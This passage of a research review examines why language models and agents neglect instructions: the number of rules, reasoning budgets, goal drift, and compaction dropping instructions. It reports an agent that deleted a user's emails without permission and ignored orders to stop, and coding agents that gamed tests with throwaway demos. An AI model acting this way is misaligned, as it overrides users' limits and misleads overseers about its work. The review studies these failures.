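Asking GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing did not consistently improve their work, even though GPT-5.5 and Claude did write the plans. Asking the three models to check and revise what they wrote raised the share of fully correct texts by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude.

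Retries helped more, but less than they would have if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts would turn a 30 percent chance of success into 83 percent. At that rate, retries should have raised success by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, but the largest gains were 22 to 24 points. The five texts were almost always different, yet a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Failure seems to depend more on the particular combination of rules than on luck, so it is too simple to treat each rule as an independent chance of failure.

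DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better when its output limit was raised. In the main experiment, most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning before the text. With a higher limit and no planning instructions, DeepSeek kept 87.7 percent of its pass rate with each added rule, up from 73 percent. At those rates, after seven added rules it would keep about 40 percent of its single-rule pass rate instead of 11 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384 tokens in the main experiment and came second among the 15 models, but with a limit of 4,096 it came tenth.

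This is the clearest sign of resource competition in Vasileva's results, since the reasoning and the text share one allowance. It also means that part of DeepSeek's steep decline in the table comes from a limit the experimenter set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores have a different problem. In more than half of its answers, it left out the tags around the final text, so the program also checked its reasoning against the rules.

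More room did not remove the decline, however. In the planning experiment, the average pass rate of GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek still fell by about 5 percent with each added rule without the planning instructions.

### Several problems in one prompt

Experiments with separate problems are easier to interpret than experiments with several rules for one text, because solving one problem doesn't restrict the answer to another. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models several questions in one prompt, with instructions to answer them one by one. The questions came from seven existing benchmarks, and each question appeared once in every position.

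Strong models did just as well on easy questions when they got several at once. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.2 percent of the word problems in GSM8K whether it got them one at a time or in groups of three to twelve. But on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems from 2024, it solved 81.7 percent when it got one at a time and an average of 52.5 percent when it got two to five at once. These scores count each problem separately, so the drop can't be explained by larger groups having more chances for an error.

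The next table gives the share of AIME24 problems solved and, in brackets, the average number solved per prompt. The second and third models are smaller, with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Problems in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled 32B model | Distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% (0.8) | 73% (0.7) | 54% (0.5) |
| 2 | 67% (1.3) | 63% (1.3) | 35% (0.7) |
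| 3 | 58% (1.7) | 56% (1.7) | 17% (0.5) |
| 4 | 54% (2.2) | 49% (1.9) | 8% (0.3) |
| 5 | 31% (1.6) | 42% (2.1) | 6% (0.3) |

A hard limit on capacity can't fully explain these numbers. An agent that divided a fixed capacity well would never solve fewer problems because it was given an extra one, since it could ignore the extra one. But the 7B model solved an average of 0.5 problems when given one problem and 0.3 when given five, so it would have done better to ignore the last four. DeepSeek-R1 also solved fewer problems when given five than when given four.

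Pan and colleagues found that when the 7B model got several problems, it spent much of its reasoning on the first and left too little for the rest. Models that did better, including DeepSeek-R1, used fewer tokens on the first problem when others followed. But DeepSeek-R1 still often answered the first problem and omitted later ones.

Training a model to reason more briefly also helped. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models both solved 83.4 percent of the problems in MATH500, another set of competition problems, when given one problem at a time. When given nine at a time, the model trained to be concise solved 67 percent and the other solved 22 percent.

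To test whether the output limit explained the lower scores, Pan and colleagues raised it from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000 for the two distilled models in the table. The average score on AIME24 with two to five problems at once barely changed, going from 52.5 to 52.8 percent for the larger model and from 16.5 to 16.2 percent for the smaller one. The researchers did not repeat this test with DeepSeek-R1 itself.

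Raising the token limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro in Vasileva's experiment, but that limit started at 4,096 tokens. The limit in REST was about eight times as high, and at that level, how the distilled models used their tokens seems to have mattered more than the limit. A higher limit also does little for a model that gets stuck repeating itself. Endless repetition and cut-off answers accounted for almost half of the errors that Light-R1-7B, another small model, made on AIME24.

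Poor allocation may be only part of the explanation. Long reasoning about one problem stays in the context window while the model works on the next, and Pan and colleagues suggest that it can act as noise. Giving each problem its own prompt would avoid both difficulties, but that is possible only when the problems are independent.

### When position matters

An instruction's position in the prompt mattered in IFScale and REST but hardly at all in Vasileva's experiment. For IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the keywords by the rate for the first third. The two rates were almost equal for short lists. The bias towards early keywords was greatest with 150 to 200 keywords and mostly faded above 300, when the models omitted keywords throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first therefore helps most at intermediate lengths.

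Vasileva shuffled the rules in each prompt and found that position explained well under 1 percent of the variation in whether the model followed a rule. Vasileva's lists had at most twelve rules, so this result agrees with IFScale, which found little position bias in short lists.

REST had only a few problems per prompt and still found a clear advantage for the early ones. This is probably because a model works through separate problems in order, so a problem's position determines when the model reaches it and how many tokens are left for it. The rules for an essay, by contrast, all apply to the same text, so the model doesn't deal with the first rule before the last.

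The order of the whole list can matter even if no single position has an advantage. In REST, models did better when the easy problems came first, because a hard problem at the start often led to long reasoning. Vasileva cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which the order of constraints changed performance by up to 25 percent. Shuffling the rules averages out these effects, so Vasileva's result doesn't contradict these findings.

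### Instructions that do not apply yet

In Duncan's 2008 experiment, people broke more rules if they had also learned a rule they never needed. Vasileva describes a 2026 study by Lv and colleagues that suggests a similar effect in language models. As the number of sub-tasks in a prompt grew, performance fell from 60 to 48 percent, and the researchers traced part of the drop to sub-tasks that were not active at the time.

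Their explanation concerns *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. A model has many attention units, and in a standard unit the weights on the tokens add up to one. Any weight on an inactive instruction therefore leaves less for the active ones, although other units may make up for this. Lv and colleagues recovered 6 to 10 percentage points of performance without retraining by steering attention towards the active sub-tasks. Agents on long tasks may be especially prone to this problem because many of their instructions apply only occasionally.

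## Observations of AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent on a long task works in a loop. A language model reads the record so far and chooses an action, such as running a command. A surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Besides its main task, the agent usually has duties that don't directly produce the next result, such as checking its own work or keeping to a limit the user set at the start. These duties are compatible with the main task but can get too little attention.

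### How much agents check their work

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 runs totaling 4,842 steps. The agents worked on 45 tasks (4 easy, 26 medium and 15 hard) from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in three harnesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus each ran in one of them.

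Another model, GPT-5.5, divided what the agent wrote at each step among seven categories: planning, acting, interpreting the last result, checking, correcting an earlier mistake, going off task, and anything else. A step could count as, for example, 70 percent acting and 30 percent planning.

Checking made up at most 14 percent of the output in any of the five set-ups. Agents did almost none early in a run and most of it in the last fifth. Of the third of runs with the smallest share of checking, 36 percent passed, compared with 74 percent of the third with the largest share. No run passed without any checking.

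Failure can itself lower the share of steps an agent spends checking. An agent that leaves checking until the end never reaches that stage if it gets stuck. The same amount of checking is also a smaller share of a longer run, since three steps are 20 percent of a 15-step run but only 7.5 percent of a 40-step run. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a study of coding agents by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones, although in 72 to 81 percent of the failures the agent had already identified the file it needed to change. The extra steps mostly repeated earlier work. Testing whether more checking makes agents succeed more often would require making some agents check earlier and leaving the others alone.

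Shen and colleagues also sampled 150 steps and had GPT-5.5 mark which earlier steps each one needed content from. Over a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, but the number needed grew only from 1.4 to 3. The average share needed fell from 33 to 14 percent. An agent therefore has to find what it needs among more and more text about other duties, though the study doesn't establish that agents missed anything as a result.

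### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. An agent's goal might be to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, while news articles and emails put pressure on it to pursue profit but contained no order to change its goal. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suited its goal when there was no pressure, and 60 percent when there was, its drift score was 0.2.

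When the assigned goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one reduced drift in every model.

Arike and colleagues designed the two goals to require mutually exclusive investments, so most of this drift is not neglect. But they also measured drift through inaction. In one version, the agent first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its original one, which meant selling the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal. An agent could buy the right new stocks and still fail to sell the old ones. This is closer to neglect, since buying and selling are compatible.

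Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But many of these models drifted when they took over a portfolio from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and could read the record of its drift. In the longest version of the goal-switching test, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

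Some of the stock went unsold because of how the instructions were worded. GPT-5 mini already had the time and tools to sell, and it recovered completely in a related test when Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the agent already held.

An agent can also drift when nothing pushes it towards another goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that has to answer a question in several stages. Its first search identifies the actress it needs to know about, but it runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. The agent still has the goal of answering the question, but a subgoal takes up its steps, much as the mail's subgoals crowded out the calendar in NARS. In their other example, the agent that checks a team's answers checks too much, and keeps rejecting answers that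 are already good enough.

The proposed remedy is a separate model that watches the agent and intervenes when it drifts. Across seven sets of questions, it raised performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. Without special training, the same kind of supervisor added only 1.84 points, and in a team of five agents it made the results worse.

### Instructions lost in a summary

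When the record approaches the limit of the context window, most harnesses ask the model to summarise it, delete the original and continue from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent no longer has it. This is more like the deletion of a goal from a full memory in NARS than like neglect, because extra processing time won't bring the instruction back.

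In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026).

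This diagnosis comes from Yue herself. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find telling the agent to "be proactive", but might have missed one. Losing an old instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new instructions to stop. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

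Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced the basic failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it was included (8 percent).

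Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task itself. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails.

In broader tests, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in records of about 100,000 tokens, and the compaction methods kept 17 percent of them on average. With records of 10,000 tokens from one set of tool-using agents, retention was as high as about 90 percent. The summaries stayed roughly the same length however long the record was, so an instruction in a long record had to compete with far more material for the same space. (The instruction was also further back in the longer records, which may have mattered as well.)

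In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on realistic long tasks. In one task, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It must not copy the original, use the internet or base its version on the original's code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

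The agents' scores often didn't show that compaction had removed instructions. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of a million tokens, performance barely changed whether the harness compacted the record at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In records of real users' coding sessions, compaction removed instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that has been removed, but a benchmark that scores only the finished program can't detect the removal or the violation.

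### Simulated agents with several needs

The agents described so far each had one main task, but *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models two equally important needs. In these simulations, each need is just a number, and the model replies with the amount to consume. The researchers tested two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each.

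With a single need, each model had to keep a level near its target while random changes pushed it up or down, and both mostly succeeded. With two such needs, both models sometimes handled one well and lost control of the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first need close to its target but consumed more and more for the second, until the second level was almost 11,000 units too high. At step 99 it consumed 325 units for the second need, which gained it 325 points but incurred a penalty of nearly 110,000.

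A shortage can't explain this, because food was unlimited, neither need affected the other, and the context window was far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation, but they did not test this.

In another test, the goals did compete, because the model had only ten units per step to divide between two stores. The fuller a store was, the less each extra unit was worth. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first store from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 units there and 154 in the second. By then, another unit would have been worth seven times as much in the second store as in the first. Even before the penalty for imbalance, equal final amounts would have earned about a third more reward, so neglecting the second store was a poor use of the small budget.

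Telling the models to balance the two stores helped but did not prevent all failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures but no failure rate, so the results don't show how common the failures were. Much stronger models now exist.

Some designers build agents to balance competing goals. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a simulated society in which an agent's production, trading and social life draw on the same time and resources. A planner works on each activity separately, then ranks the results and merges them into one plan.

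### Separate agents, budgets and reminders

Giving each duty its own agent may not protect it, even though each agent gets its own context window. When Shen and colleagues tested six existing multi-agent designs on the Terminal-Bench tasks, the agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent. Nearly all of the off-track steps repeated something an agent had already tried. Between 4 and 30 percent of the messages between agents were irrelevant to the recipient.

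They therefore built a new system, GAD, with three main changes:

- Every agent's context always contains the user's original instruction, the agent's own subtask and the conditions for completing it.
- An agent can split off a subtask only if it cites evidence from its own work that the subtask is needed. The new agent receives the results that its subtask depends on.
- A task counts as finished only after it has passed any tests that can be run and a separate reviewer, which starts with a fresh context, has approved every condition.

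The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a later, 89-task version of Terminal-Bench and on 51 hard software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| System | Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | Software tasks, Sonnet 4.6 | Software tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 57.3 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 31.4 |
| Best earlier multi-agent system | 65.2 | 57.3 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
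| GAD | 71.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| GAD without goal tracking | 69.7 | 60.7 | 58.8 | 27.5 |
| GAD without collaboration | 67.4 | 61.8 | 52.9 | 23.5 |

On the software tasks, GAD solved one more task than the best single agent with each model. On Terminal-Bench with Sonnet, it solved 13 more, but splitting off subtasks explains only some of that lead. GAD split off subtasks on 15 of the 89 tasks, and solved 7 of those 15 with splitting and 3 without it. The compulsory checks may account for much of the rest, but the researchers never removed only those checks, so the effect of earlier checking is unclear.

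Separate agents can also be trained separately. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) trained one model to set subgoals and another to carry them out. Their system handled longer tasks better than two alternatives and used tokens more efficiently, but the special training may have helped as much as the separation.

Harnesses usually limit an agent's total resources. GAD allows 1,000 tool calls and 2,000 model calls per task, with no overall token limit. Commands that check the work count towards the same 1,000 tool calls, and GAD doesn't reserve a share for them the way a scheduler can. Instead, it protects checking by blocking completion until the checks are finished. In comparisons limited to tasks both systems solved, GAD typically used about 50,000 tokens, while the other multi-agent systems used 105,000 to 170,000.

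Foster argues that a limit of this kind is not enough, because it stops a program regardless of its work's value, and that agents need budgets tied to the value of their goals. *The Energy Society* (2026) partly implements this idea in a simulation where every token an agent produces reduces its chance of survival. But the experiment compares selfish and shared objectives, so it doesn't test whether a budget protects a neglected duty.

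The evidence for restating instructions is stronger. Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects standing instructions separately and adds them to each new summary. It kept more than 90 percent of the instructions, and models then followed them 93 to 96 percent of the time. When the summariser was simply asked to preserve such instructions, it kept fewer than 40 percent in long chats.

Saving the full record to a file is less promising. Salle and colleagues found that it did not improve task scores, and on a test of reproducing research papers it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not measure compliance with rules here, but an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it in the file.

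### Shortage, lack of skill or poor incentives

Changing one condition at a time can help show why an agent falls short. When Salle and colleagues let GPT-5.3-Codex accumulate 260,000 tokens before compaction instead of 160,000, its score on the research papers rose from 0.38 to about 0.60, so the smaller limit had been lowering its score. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at both settings, so the effect of a smaller limit also depends on how well a model works within it.

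Incentives can make a goal look neglected in the same way. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had to write a software library. They built too little of it when they had no access to the tests. Given access, they passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and left the library itself unused or missing. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, these agents put their effort into what was measured, so more computing time might only have produced a better demonstration.

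*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that agents on SWE-Marathon, a set of extremely long software tasks, used a great many tokens, checked their own work poorly and sometimes gamed the scoring. Nobody can tell from these records alone whether the agents checked poorly because they had too little computation available, didn't know how to check, or had been rewarded in training for passing tests by any means.
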